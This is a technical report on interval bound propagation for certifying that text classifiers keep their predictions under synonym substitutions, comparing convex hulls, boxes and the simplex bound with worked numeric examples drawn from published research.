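# Interval bound propagation over convex hulls of word substitutions

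## The problem: proving that no combination of synonyms changes a prediction

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving limits on what a neural network can output. It starts with a range for each number that enters the network, then works out a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. Researchers apply it to text classifiers, which give a piece of writing a label such as "positive" or "negative". With a single proof, they can establish that the label stays the same for every combination of synonyms substituted for the original words.

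The need for proofs arose because harmless rewordings can fool these classifiers. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled one review, which complained of terrible acting and a terrible plot, as negative with 78% confidence. It labelled the same review positive after the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the model had at first classified correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. When twenty volunteers classified altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Even a single substitution can be enough. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues,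 2019) describes a model that changed its prediction for a review from negative to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend the model by adding 1,000 attacked reviews to the training data and retraining it. The retrained model classified those reviews almost perfectly, but fresh attacks on test reviews worked as well as before. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides defences into methods that train on attacked examples, methods that control the perturbation, and methods that produce certificates. IBP produces certificates, which are proofs that no attack of a stated kind can change a particular model's prediction on a particular text.

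### The classifier and the texts it must withstand

The model first replaces each word $w$ with a word vector $\phi(w)$, a list of numbers of fixed length. Jia and colleagues start from vectors of 300 numbers. A text of $L$ words enters the network as $L$ vectors, and the network turns them into one score per class, called a logit. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, so the prediction depends only on the differences between logits. If "positive" scores 2.1 and "negative" scores 0.4, the difference, called the margin, is 1.7, and adding ten to both scores would not change it. With two classes, the network can instead output a single logit whose sign determines the label. To prove that a prediction holds, one has to show that no combination of synonyms can reduce the margin to zero.

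Next comes the list of what an attacker may do. Write the text as $x = x_1, \dots, x_L$ and its correct label as $y$. For each position $i$, the substitution set $S(x,i)$ contains the words allowed there, including the original word $x_i$. The perturbation set contains every text that one can form by choosing one allowed word at each position:

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

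The attacker may replace every word at once but may not insert, delete or reorder words. Jia and colleagues also test on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, the attacker may change only the hypothesis.

If $f(\tilde{x}, y)$ is the model's loss on a text, the robust loss is the worst value over the perturbation set:

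$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} f(\tilde{x}, y).$$

If $f$ is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the robust loss is 0 exactly when the model classifies every permitted text correctly. This means that the margin $s_y(\tilde{x}) - s_k(\tilde{x})$, where $s_k$ is the logit for class $k$, must be positive for every wrong class $k$ and every $\tilde{x}$ in $B(x)$.

Jia and colleagues adapt their substitution sets from Alzantot and colleagues. The candidates for a word are those of its eight nearest neighbours that lie within a fixed distance in a space of "counter-fitted" word vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), by Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues, introduced the method, which adjusts existing word vectors so that antonyms end up far apart. Jia and colleagues use these vectors only to choose candidates, and the classifier uses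 a different set. At test time, they filter the candidates with a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words. They keep a candidate if putting it into the original text lowers the log-probability of the surrounding window (six words on each side) by no more than 5. In training, they omit this filter and train the classifier against all the candidates.

Jia and colleagues fix the list of substitutions for every word in advance, using the original text, so the choice at one position does not affect the choices available at the others. The earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues applied substitutions one after another and recomputed the candidates from the altered text each time. One swap could therefore permit or forbid another, and a word could drift from the original through several replacements.

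Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would ensure that no swap changes a prediction, but it would make too many words indistinguishable. Jia and colleagues found that neighbourhoods chain together, because a word's neighbours have neighbours of their own. Out of a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the vectors would be of little use to a sentiment classifier.

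The certificate covers only substitutions from the synonym lists. According to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), this is a serious weakness of most certified defences, because a real attacker can use words that the defender did not list.

### Too many texts to try

The direct way to compute the robust loss is to run the classifier on every text in $B(x)$. Because the positions are independent, the number of texts is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets:

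$$|B(x)| = |S(x,1)| \times |S(x,2)| \times \dots \times |S(x,L)|.$$

Twelve words with three choices each give 531,441 texts. Jia and colleagues count a median of $10^{31}$ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A review with 33 replaceable words and nine choices for each exceeds the median. Classifying $10^{31}$ texts at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

Enumeration works when the attacker may change only a few words of a short sentence. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, set a substitution budget $\delta$, the largest number of positions that may change at once. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and counted the variants of the test sentence that has the most. Synonyms give 49 variants with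 one change, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. Typing errors, which replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard, give 1,436,026 with three changes. A computer can still check that many variants given enough time, so these small cases are useful for testing how reliable an attack is.

### What a failed attack is worth

An attack searches the perturbation set for a text that the model gets wrong. Jia and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 60 altered texts, repeatedly combines and mutates them in favour of those that most damage the prediction, and stops after 40 rounds. Finding an error proves that the model can be fooled, but finding none doesn't prove that it can't, because the model might still get one of the untried texts wrong.

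Attacks miss damaging substitutions often enough to matter. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level SST model on attacked examples and tested it with HotFlip, a method that uses the network's gradients to pick damaging swaps. With three typos allowed, the model kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they tried every variant. Roughly two out of three sentences that had withstood the attack were therefore breakable. For synonyms, where the sets are much smaller, the same comparison gave 76.8% and 74.6%. Even there, HotFlip missed some single-word changes that flipped a prediction, such as replacing "provides" with "gives" in a sentence about a romp that Hollywood too rarely provides. Attacks on image classifiers can also miss errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives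 the example of a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 steps of a strong gradient attack with ten random restarts, although an exhaustive search found an equally small perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

The quantity one would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. For long reviews nobody can compute it by enumeration, but it lies between two numbers that one can compute. Accuracy under attack is never below it, since the attack may miss errors. Certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which a method such as IBP proves that no error exists, is never above it, since the method may fail to find a proof that exists. So

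$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy depends on the model. Jia and colleagues report bounds of 0.3% and 35.2% for an IMDB classifier trained on data augmented with random substitutions, which leaves its robust accuracy almost unknown. For a classifier trained with IBP, the bounds are 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates that give the lower bound took five seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack that gives the upper bound took more than three hours on the same reviews.

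### Proving more than necessary

A certificate avoids enumeration by proving that the classifier is right everywhere on a larger, simpler set that contains all the permitted inputs. This statement is stronger than the original but easier to prove, and it implies that the classifier is right on every permitted text. The larger set is called a relaxation, or over-approximation. A method that works this way is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input on which some allowed substitution changes the prediction. However, it can fail to certify an input that no allowed substitution affects, because a failed proof may be due either to a real error or to a point in the larger set that corresponds to no permitted text.

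The rest of this report uses two relaxations of a substitution set, the convex hull and the box. Both are easy to picture if each word vector has only two numbers, so that each word is a point in the plane. The convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It consists of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The box is the smallest rectangle that contains the points and has sides parallel to the axes, so it consists of one interval for each coordinate. The box contains the hull and usually extends beyond it at the corners, where there are no words or weighted averages of words. If the classifier goes wrong only in those corners, a proof based on the box fails even though every permitted text is safe.

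The wasted corners are acceptable because a box with 300 coordinates is still only 300 pairs of numbers, which are easy to push through a network. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general when the inputs form a continuous region. Solvers that do find it can take exponential time. IBP therefore relaxes the problem again at each layer, enclosing everything the layer can produce in a new box and passing that box to the next layer.

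### Where the method comes from

Interval bound propagation is based on interval arithmetic, which is older than modern neural networks and computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if one quantity lies in $[1,2]$ and another in $[3,5]$, their sum lies in $[4,7]$. Mathematicians developed interval arithmetic to control rounding and measurement errors, and its best-known early treatment is Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*.

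Three papers in 2018, two of them from largely the same team at DeepMind, used interval bound propagation or close relatives of it to train image classifiers with guarantees. Dvijotham and colleagues propagated simple bounds through the layers as a preliminary step and trained a second network, the verifier, to supply sharper ones. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) offered several ways of carrying sets of inputs through a network, which traded precision against speed. Gowal and colleagues then argued that the crudest bounds, plain intervals, were enough. These take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, and although they are often loose for an arbitrary network, a network trained against them can adapt until they are tight. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3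 on a scale from 0 to 1, this cut the share of test images without a proof of correctness from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%.

Two papers applied IBP to text in September 2019. Jia and colleagues, at Stanford, let the attacker replace every word, and derived interval formulas for the multiplications and softmax operations inside language models of the time. Huang and colleagues, at DeepMind, limited the number of changes and covered typing errors as well as synonyms. Research on the same kind of attack continues, and *S-GBT* (2026) still cites IBP as an established way to compute lower bounds on robustness.

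Both groups had to deal with a problem that does not arise with images. When every pixel may move up or down by up to a fixed amount, the permitted images form a box, so interval arithmetic applies directly. A substitution set is a handful of separate points, so one must first choose a continuous region that contains them.

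## From a list of synonyms to a convex hull and a box

The proof has to cover every point in the chosen region, so a good region leaves little empty space around the word vectors.

### Three words and the regions around them

Suppose that word vectors have only two numbers, and that one position of a text allows three words: "good" at $(1,1)$, "great" at $(2,2)$ and "fine" at $(0,0.5)$. In general, the list at position $i$ is

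$$V_i = \{\phi(w) : w \in S(x,i)\}.$$

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that earlier defences used a ball of fixed radius around the original word as the region, which may not include all the substitutes. A ball of radius 1.2 around "good" contains "fine" but leaves out "great", so a proof over that ball would not cover "great". A ball that reaches "great" needs a radius of $\sqrt{2}$ and has an area of about 6.3, most of it far from any of the three words.

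The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the word vectors, fits much more closely:

$$\operatorname{conv}(V_i) = \Big\{ \sum_{w \in S(x,i)} \lambda_w\, \phi(w) \;:\; \lambda_w \ge 0,\; \sum_{w} \lambda_w = 1 \Big\}.$$

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains the words. For the three words, the hull is a thin triangle with an area of 0.25.

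Jia and colleagues use a box. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$, the lower and upper bounds for coordinate $j$ at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

The box $\operatorname{Box}_i$ is the set of vectors in which each coordinate lies between its two bounds. In the example, the first coordinates are 1, 2 and 0, and the second coordinates are 1, 2 and 0.5, so the box is $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$, with an area of 3.

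The box always contains the hull. Coordinate $j$ of a weighted average of vectors is the same weighted average of their $j$-th coordinates, and an average of numbers lies between the smallest and the largest of them. This gives the chain

$$V_i \;\subseteq\; \operatorname{conv}(V_i) \;\subseteq\; \operatorname{Box}_i.$$

Jia and colleagues propagate the box through the network. They don't use the hull in the computation, but the box approximates it, and they judge a set of word vectors by how closely a box can fit around its hulls. Their released code stores the possible word vectors at a position as a set of discrete choices, then converts them into intervals by taking the minimum and maximum of each coordinate.

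Papers on the subject sometimes call a box a convex hull. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write that they obtain the input bounds by "constructing the convex hull" of the synonyms, but their formula takes the coordinatewise minimum and maximum, which gives a box. *NLP Verification* (2024) distinguishes the two, drawing boxes around the vectors of whole sentences and describing the convex hull as a more precise shape for the same points.

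### From one position to a whole text

The attacker chooses a word at each position independently of the others, so the vectors of all permitted texts form the product $V = V_1 \times \dots \times V_L$. Taking products preserves the inclusions:

$$V_1 \times \dots \times V_L \;\subseteq\; \operatorname{conv}(V_1) \times \dots \times \operatorname{conv}(V_L) \;\subseteq\; \operatorname{Box}_1 \times \dots \times \operatorname{Box}_L.$$

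One might worry that building a separate hull at each position gives a larger region than a single hull around all the texts. In fact the two are equal. Take a text of two words and a point in the product of the hulls, with $\sum_k \lambda_k v_k$ at the first position and $\sum_m \mu_m v'_m$ at the second. The same point is a weighted average of complete texts:

$$\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k v_k,\; \sum_m \mu_m v'_m\Big) = \sum_k \sum_m \lambda_k \mu_m\, (v_k, v'_m).$$

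The products $\lambda_k\mu_m$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the point lies in the hull of the permitted texts. Repeating the step extends this to texts of any length. Conversely, averaging complete texts averages the vectors at each position, so every point in the hull of the texts also lies in the product of the hulls at each position. The product is therefore the smallest convex region that contains every permitted text. It can have as many corners as there are permitted texts, about $10^{31}$ for a typical film review, but a short list of vectors at each position fully describes it.

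This assumes that a word's vector does not depend on its neighbours and that the attacker may change every word. Contextual embeddings compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so changing one word would move the vectors at other positions too. Huang and colleagues exclude them. If the attacker may change only a few words, most of the product consists of texts with too many changes, and Huang and colleagues use a tighter region called the simplex bound.

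### Why the hull is exact for an affine score

An affine function $s(v) = a^\top v + b$ multiplies each coordinate of $v$ by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Its highest and lowest values over a hull always occur at corners, which are word vectors.

To prove this, take any point $v = \sum_w \lambda_w \phi(w)$ of the hull. The weights $\lambda_w$ sum to one, so $b = \sum_w \lambda_w b$, and

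$$s(v) = a^\top \sum_w \lambda_w \phi(w) + \sum_w \lambda_w b = \sum_w \lambda_w\, s(\phi(w)).$$

The score at $v$ is thus a weighted average of the scores of the words, and it cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Since the words themselves belong to the hull, the bounds are exact:

$$\max_{v \in \operatorname{conv}(V_i)} s(v) = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} s(\phi(w)),$$

and likewise for the minimum. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, use the same fact in a more general form: a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over any closed and bounded set as over the hull of that set. They apply it mainly to attacks that change a few pixels of an image, where the permitted images do not form a convex set.

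For a whole text, an affine score has one group of weights for each position, $s(v_1, \dots, v_L) = b + \sum_i a_i^\top v_i$. Each term depends on the word at one position, and the choice there does not restrict the choices elsewhere. One can therefore maximize every term separately:

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} s(\tilde{x}) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \max_{w \in S(x,i)} a_i^\top \phi(w).$$

The work now grows with the sum of the sizes of the substitution sets, rather than with their product as in enumeration. For twelve positions with three choices each, the formula needs 36 terms and covers all 531,441 texts. For 33 positions with nine choices each, it needs 297 terms and covers about $3 \times 10^{31}$ texts.

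If a classifier's margin is affine, the same calculation with minima in place of maxima gives the lowest margin over all permitted texts. If that margin is positive, the prediction holds for every permitted text. Otherwise, choosing the minimizing word at each position produces a counterexample, a text whose margin is zero or negative. With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each wrong class.

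The text classifiers are not affine. Even the simplest model that Jia and colleagues test on film reviews, which averages the word vectors and ignores word order, passes the average through a two-layer network. But the argument does apply to a single first-layer unit in many networks. Such a unit computes an affine function and then applies an activation function, often the ReLU, $\operatorname{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the unit still has its extremes at corners. Huang and colleagues use this to bound their first layer by running it on each corner of their region and recording each unit's smallest and largest values, so they never need to construct the hull.

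### What the box adds

Suppose the classifier computes the score $s(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and predicts "positive" when it is above zero. The three words and two corners of the box have the following scores.

| Point | Coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| "great" | $(2, 2)$ | 1 |
| "fine" | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| box corner with the lowest score | $(0, 2)$ | −1 |
| box corner with the highest score | $(2, 0.5)$ | 2.5 |

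By the corner argument, the scores over the hull fill $[0.5, 1]$, which proves that all three words keep the label "positive". The scores over the box fill $[-1, 2.5]$. The lower bound is negative, so the box gives no certificate, although the classifier labels every permitted word correctly.

The lowest score comes from the corner $(0,2)$, which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great". Every corner of a box can mix words in this way, and for a general affine score the effect is to exchange a maximum with a sum:

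$$\underbrace{\max_{w} \sum_j a_j\, \phi(w)_j}_{\text{hull}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_j \max_{w}\, a_j\, \phi(w)_j}_{\text{box}}.$$

All the coordinates on the left must come from a single word, while each coordinate on the right may come from whichever word is worst for it. The two sides are equal only if some word is the worst choice in every coordinate with a non-zero weight.

The error remains when a model averages over a longer text. Suppose a model averages the word vectors and then applies the score $x_1 - x_2 + 1$, and every position allows the same three words. The permitted variants of a text of any length score between 0.5 and 1, but the boxes give $[-1, 2.5]$ because they allow the worst corner at every position at once.

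How loose the bound is depends on the score as well as on the box. If the score is $x_1 + x_2$, the words score 2, 4 and 0.5, and the box gives $[0.5, 4]$, which is exactly the range over the hull. "Great" is the largest word in both coordinates and "fine" the smallest, so the box attains its highest and lowest scores at these two words. The box has twelve times the area of the triangle, but no point in the extra area scores outside that range.

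Volume is therefore a poor guide to precision, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also found in experiments on images. They compared proofs over the exact hull of few-pixel changes with proofs over two larger regions, a box and a many-sided shape with almost the same volume as the hull when many pixels can change. When the attacker could change more than four pixels, more proofs succeeded over the box than over the many-sided shape, even though the box had a far greater volume.

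Still, the difference in size between the box and the hull gives some idea of how much empty space a proof has to cover. Dong and colleagues note that a box's unnecessary volume can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a space of 300, just as a flat triangle has no volume in a room. If the words differ in every coordinate, the box does have a volume, and at most nine of its $2^{300}$ corners, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, can be permitted words.

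A box may also contain the vector of a word that is not on the list. Suppose the vocabulary includes "dull" at $(0.5, 2)$. This point lies inside $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$ but outside the triangle, and it scores −0.5, so the classifier correctly labels it negative. A certificate based on the box would have to cover "dull" too, so it could hold only if the classifier mislabeled that word as positive. The code released by Jia and colleagues includes a script that looks for such cases by listing every vocabulary word whose vector falls inside a given box.

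Other words should rarely fall inside the box when the vectors have 300 coordinates. If ten vectors had independent, identically distributed coordinates, the tenth would fall between the extremes of the other nine with probability 0.8 in any one coordinate, and with probability $0.8^{300}$, or about $10^{-29}$, in all 300. Real word vectors have correlated coordinates, and related words tend to lie close together, so the true chance is higher, but most of the box should still contain no words.

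### Hull points that are not words

Since the hull is exact for affine scores, it is tempting to blame the box for all the lost precision. With a nonlinear network, the hull can lose precision as well. Give the three words a different score, computed with two ReLU units:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + \operatorname{ReLU}(0.5 - x_1) - 0.25.$$

The score equals the distance of $x_1$ from 0.5, minus 0.25. "Good" and "fine" both score 0.25 and "great" scores 1.25, so the classifier labels all three words positive. The point $(0.5, 0.75)$, halfway between "good" and "fine", belongs to the hull and scores −0.25. No permitted text contains this point, but it makes it impossible to prove that the whole hull is classified as positive. Tighter bounds would not help, since the negative score is the network's actual output at that point.

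The corner argument fails here because the score of an average is no longer the average of the scores. A ReLU of an affine function is convex, so its value at the midpoint of a line segment is never above the average of its values at the two ends. A sum of such units with positive weights still has its maximum over the hull at a corner, but its minimum may lie inside. With negative weights, the minimum is at a corner and the maximum may lie inside. Networks usually combine positive and negative weights, so neither the maximum nor the minimum has to be at a word.

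Knowing the hull at the input does not provide a hull at later layers, because the images of its corners may not enclose everything a layer can produce. For example, applying the ReLU to each coordinate on the line segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ moves the ends to $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ but leaves the midpoint at $(0,0)$, which is not on the segment between the new ends. Starting from the hull therefore still requires a further relaxation. A box is easier to handle, because applying the ReLU to each coordinate produces another box, whose bounds are the ReLU of the old ones.

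Dong and colleagues train classifiers on attacked examples, which they find by searching the hull for the weighted average that most damages the prediction. This worst point is usually a mixture of several words and not a word itself, so they add an entropy penalty, which is large when the weights are spread over many words and zero when one word has all the weight. On film reviews, with a convolutional network, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces words one at a time in order of their importance to the prediction. Training on mixtures that no attacker can use evidently prepared the network poorly for real substitutions. However, the penalty only steers a search, and Dong and colleagues measure robustness with attacks instead of proofs. A certificate over the hull has to hold at every point, so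 it cannot give the mixtures less weight.

### The box depends on the choice of axes

Rotating all the word vectors together rotates their hull without changing its shape. It can change the shape of the box, though, because the box's sides have to stay parallel to the axes. In the example, the three words lie close to a diagonal line, which is about the worst arrangement for fitting a box tightly around them.

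We can describe the same words by the sum and the difference of their coordinates, $p = x_1 + x_2$ and $q = x_1 - x_2$. The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones. "Good" becomes $(2, 0)$, "great" becomes $(4, 0)$ and "fine" becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the new box is $[0.5, 4] \times [-0.5, 0]$. The score $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ becomes $q + 1$, and its range over the box is $[0.5, 1]$, the same as over the hull. In the original units, the box's area falls from 3 to 0.875, while the triangle's area is still 0.25.

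Only changes that mix coordinates have this effect. Adding the same vector to every word, or stretching one axis, moves or stretches the box along with the points, so the box fits them as well as before.

Pretrained word vectors are not designed to fit closely inside axis-aligned boxes. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe, a widely used set of vectors fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other. The fit depends on dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so nothing in the training objective makes synonyms line up with the axes. Jia and colleagues illustrate the problem by showing the same five words in two vector spaces, one where the box leaves large empty corners around the hull and one where it fits closely.

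### Transforming each word before taking the bounds

Their remedy is to let the network learn better coordinates. They pass each pre-trained vector $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ through a learned linear layer $g$ and a ReLU, and treat the result as the vector of the word:

$$\phi(w) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w))\big).$$

They then take the minimum and maximum over these transformed vectors. Training can adjust $g$ to make the hulls more like boxes. Wang and colleagues also put a linear layer before their convolutional layers to control the shape of the hull.

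One could instead draw the box around the pre-trained vectors and push that box through $g$ with interval arithmetic. Both orders are sound, but transforming the words first is never looser and usually tighter. To see why, consider one output of $g$, with weights $a_k$ and constant $c$. The two upper bounds on this output are

$$\max_w \Big(\sum_k a_k\, \phi^{\text{pre}}(w)_k\Big) + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \max_w \big(a_k\, \phi^{\text{pre}}(w)_k\big) + c.$$

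Transforming the words first gives the left-hand bound, and drawing the box first gives the right-hand bound. The two differ in the order of the maximum and the sum, just as the hull and the box do, so the left-hand bound is never higher. Similarly, the lower bound from transforming first is never lower than the one from drawing the box first. The ReLU preserves the order of the bounds. Transforming first gives the exact range of each output over the allowed words, because it calculates the output for every word and takes the smallest and largest values.

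Suppose one unit of the learned layer computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. Applied to the three words, it gives 1, 1 and 0.5, so its interval is $[0.5, 1]$. If one draws the box first, the affine part has the range $[-1, 2.5]$, which the ReLU turns into $[0, 2.5]$, an interval five times as wide. Jia and colleagues found that to train a model with high certified accuracy, they needed both the learned layer and to apply it to the words before drawing the box.

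The argument also holds for nonlinear layers and for several layers in sequence. As long as the network processes each word separately, nine vectors at the input remain nine vectors, however complicated the processing, and one can take their minimum and maximum at the end. This adds little computation, because a word has the same transformed vector wherever it occurs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 50,000 evaluations cover every substitution set in every text until training changes the layers.

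According to Jia and colleagues, one must take the bounds before the model combines information from several words. If a convolutional filter spans three neighbouring words and each position has nine choices, one output of the filter already has $9^3 = 729$ possible inputs. One could still list these, but the next output shares two of its three words with this one, and the choices for the shared words have to agree. Separate lists for the two outputs would not enforce that agreement, and keeping track of it makes the lists grow towards the full product of the substitution sets, which is too large to enumerate.

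For one affine unit that combines several words, adding up the extremes at each position still gives the exact range, by the formula for whole texts. But the resulting interval doesn't record which words led to which value, and the layers above receive only such intervals. In the averaging model, this record is lost when the word vectors are added up. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward, loses it at the second word, and an attention layer loses it as soon as it compares one word with another.

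## A tighter region when only a few words may change

The regions described so far let the attacker replace every word at once. A substitution budget $\delta$ limits how many words the attacker may replace. For twelve words with two substitutes each, a budget of two leaves 289 of the 531,441 possible texts: the original, 24 with one change and 264 with two.

The smallest box around the texts with at most one changed word is the same as the box for unlimited changes. Each interval in the box covers one coordinate at one position, and a single substitution can put any allowed word at that position. As Huang and colleagues point out, the box still contains texts in which every word has been changed.

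### Stretching the single substitutions

Huang and colleagues build their region from the $M$ texts that differ from the original by a single substitution. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ joins the word vectors of the original text into one long vector, and $\mathbf{p}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{p}^{(M)}$ are formed in the same way from the $M$ substituted texts. A text with 33 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has $M = 264$.

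If $\delta = 1$, these $M+1$ points are all the permitted texts, and their convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains them. For larger budgets the number of permitted texts grows too fast to use each one as a corner. Huang and colleagues keep the same number of corners and move each one $\delta$ times as far from the original:

$$\mathbf{z}^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{z}^{(m)} = \mathbf{x} + \delta\,(\mathbf{p}^{(m)} - \mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

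The hull of these points is the simplex bound $\mathcal{S}_\delta$. (A simplex is the counterpart of a triangle or a tetrahedron in any number of dimensions.)

To see that $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ contains every permitted text, take a text $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ that changes $k \le \delta$ positions, and let $\mathbf{p}^{(m_1)}, \dots, \mathbf{p}^{(m_k)}$ be the texts that make each of these changes alone. The changes affect different positions, so their displacements from the original add up:

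$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{r=1}^{k} (\mathbf{p}^{(m_r)} - \mathbf{x}).$$

Each displacement is $1/\delta$ times the displacement of the corresponding stretched corner. Substituting this gives

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \Big(1 - \frac{k}{\delta}\Big)\,\mathbf{x} + \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\delta}\, \mathbf{z}^{(m_r)}.$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ lies in the hull. A text that changes $\delta$ words is the plain average of $\delta$ stretched corners. If it changes fewer, the remaining weight stays on the original. The proof assumes that a word's vector does not depend on its neighbours. Otherwise, the total displacement might not equal the sum of the displacements from the individual substitutions.

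A four-word text built from the earlier example shows the effect of stretching. Each word is "good" at $(1,1)$, the substitutes are "great" at $(2,2)$ and "fine" at $(0,0.5)$, and the budget is two. A stretched corner that replaces one word with "great" has the vector $(3,3)$ at that position, and one that uses "fine" has $(-1,0)$. Neither vector corresponds to a word, and both lie outside the box $[0,2]\times[0.5,2]$. Averaging the corner that has $(3,3)$ at the first position with the corner that has $(-1,0)$ at the third gives $(2,2)$ at the first position, $(0,0.5)$ at the third and $(1,1)$ at the other two, which is the text "great good fine good".

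### Bounds for the first layer

A first-layer unit that applies the ReLU to an affine function has its extremes over a hull at the corners, as shown earlier. The bounds for unit $u$ of the first layer $h_1$ are therefore

$$\ell_u = \min_{m=0,\dots,M} h_{1,u}(\mathbf{z}^{(m)}), \qquad U_u = \max_{m=0,\dots,M} h_{1,u}(\mathbf{z}^{(m)}).$$

From the second layer on, ordinary interval arithmetic takes over.

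Suppose the first layer averages the four word vectors and computes $x_1 - x_2 + 1$. The original text scores 1. A corner stretched towards "great" also scores 1, and a corner stretched towards "fine" scores 0.75, so the simplex gives $[0.75, 1]$. This is exactly the range over the permitted texts, since changing two words to "fine" lowers the score to 0.75. If all four words could change, the range would be $[0.5, 1]$. The boxes give $[-1, 2.5]$. The simplex is tighter than the boxes here because it accounts for the budget and its corners never mix the coordinates of different substitutes.

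### What the stretching costs

The simplex was exact in that example because every position offered the attacker the same drop. Usually some positions matter more than others. For an affine score with weights $a_i$ at position $i$, define the gain at that position as the most that a substitution there can add:

$$g_i = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} a_i^\top\big(\phi(w) - \phi(x_i)\big).$$

This gain is never negative, because the attacker can always keep the original word. With a budget of $\delta$, the true maximum increase is the sum of the $\delta$ largest gains. The simplex gives $\delta$ times the largest gain, because at its highest corner the best single change is multiplied by $\delta$. The product of the hulls, which lets every word change, gives the sum of all the gains. For a budget of two, the three bounds compare as follows.

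| Gains at the positions | Exact | Simplex | Free change everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the simplex removes most of the error from ignoring the budget, but in the second row it is worse than ignoring the budget. Suppose these numbers are the amounts by which substitutions can lower a margin of 0.95. Then the second prediction is safe, and we can prove this by letting all three words change, but not by using the simplex.

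The simplex can overstate the gain by a factor of up to $\delta$, and it does so by the full factor when only one position has any effect. Once $\delta$ reaches the number of positions that affect the score, the simplex bound is no tighter than the bound that lets every word change. This matters for convolutional networks, where a first-layer unit takes input from only a few neighbouring words. A unit with a five-word window has at most five non-zero gains, so with $\delta = 3$ the simplex gives a tighter bound only if those gains add up to more than three times the largest.

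In all three regions, the vector at position $i$ has the form $\phi(x_i) + t_i\,(h_i - \phi(x_i))$, where $h_i$ is a point in the hull of the allowed words and $t_i$ is the share of a full replacement given to that position.

- The convex hull of the texts within the budget requires every share to lie between 0 and 1 and the shares to add up to at most $\delta$.
- The simplex keeps the limit on the total but lets a single share rise as high as $\delta$.
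- Free change keeps the limit of 1 on each share and drops the limit on the total.

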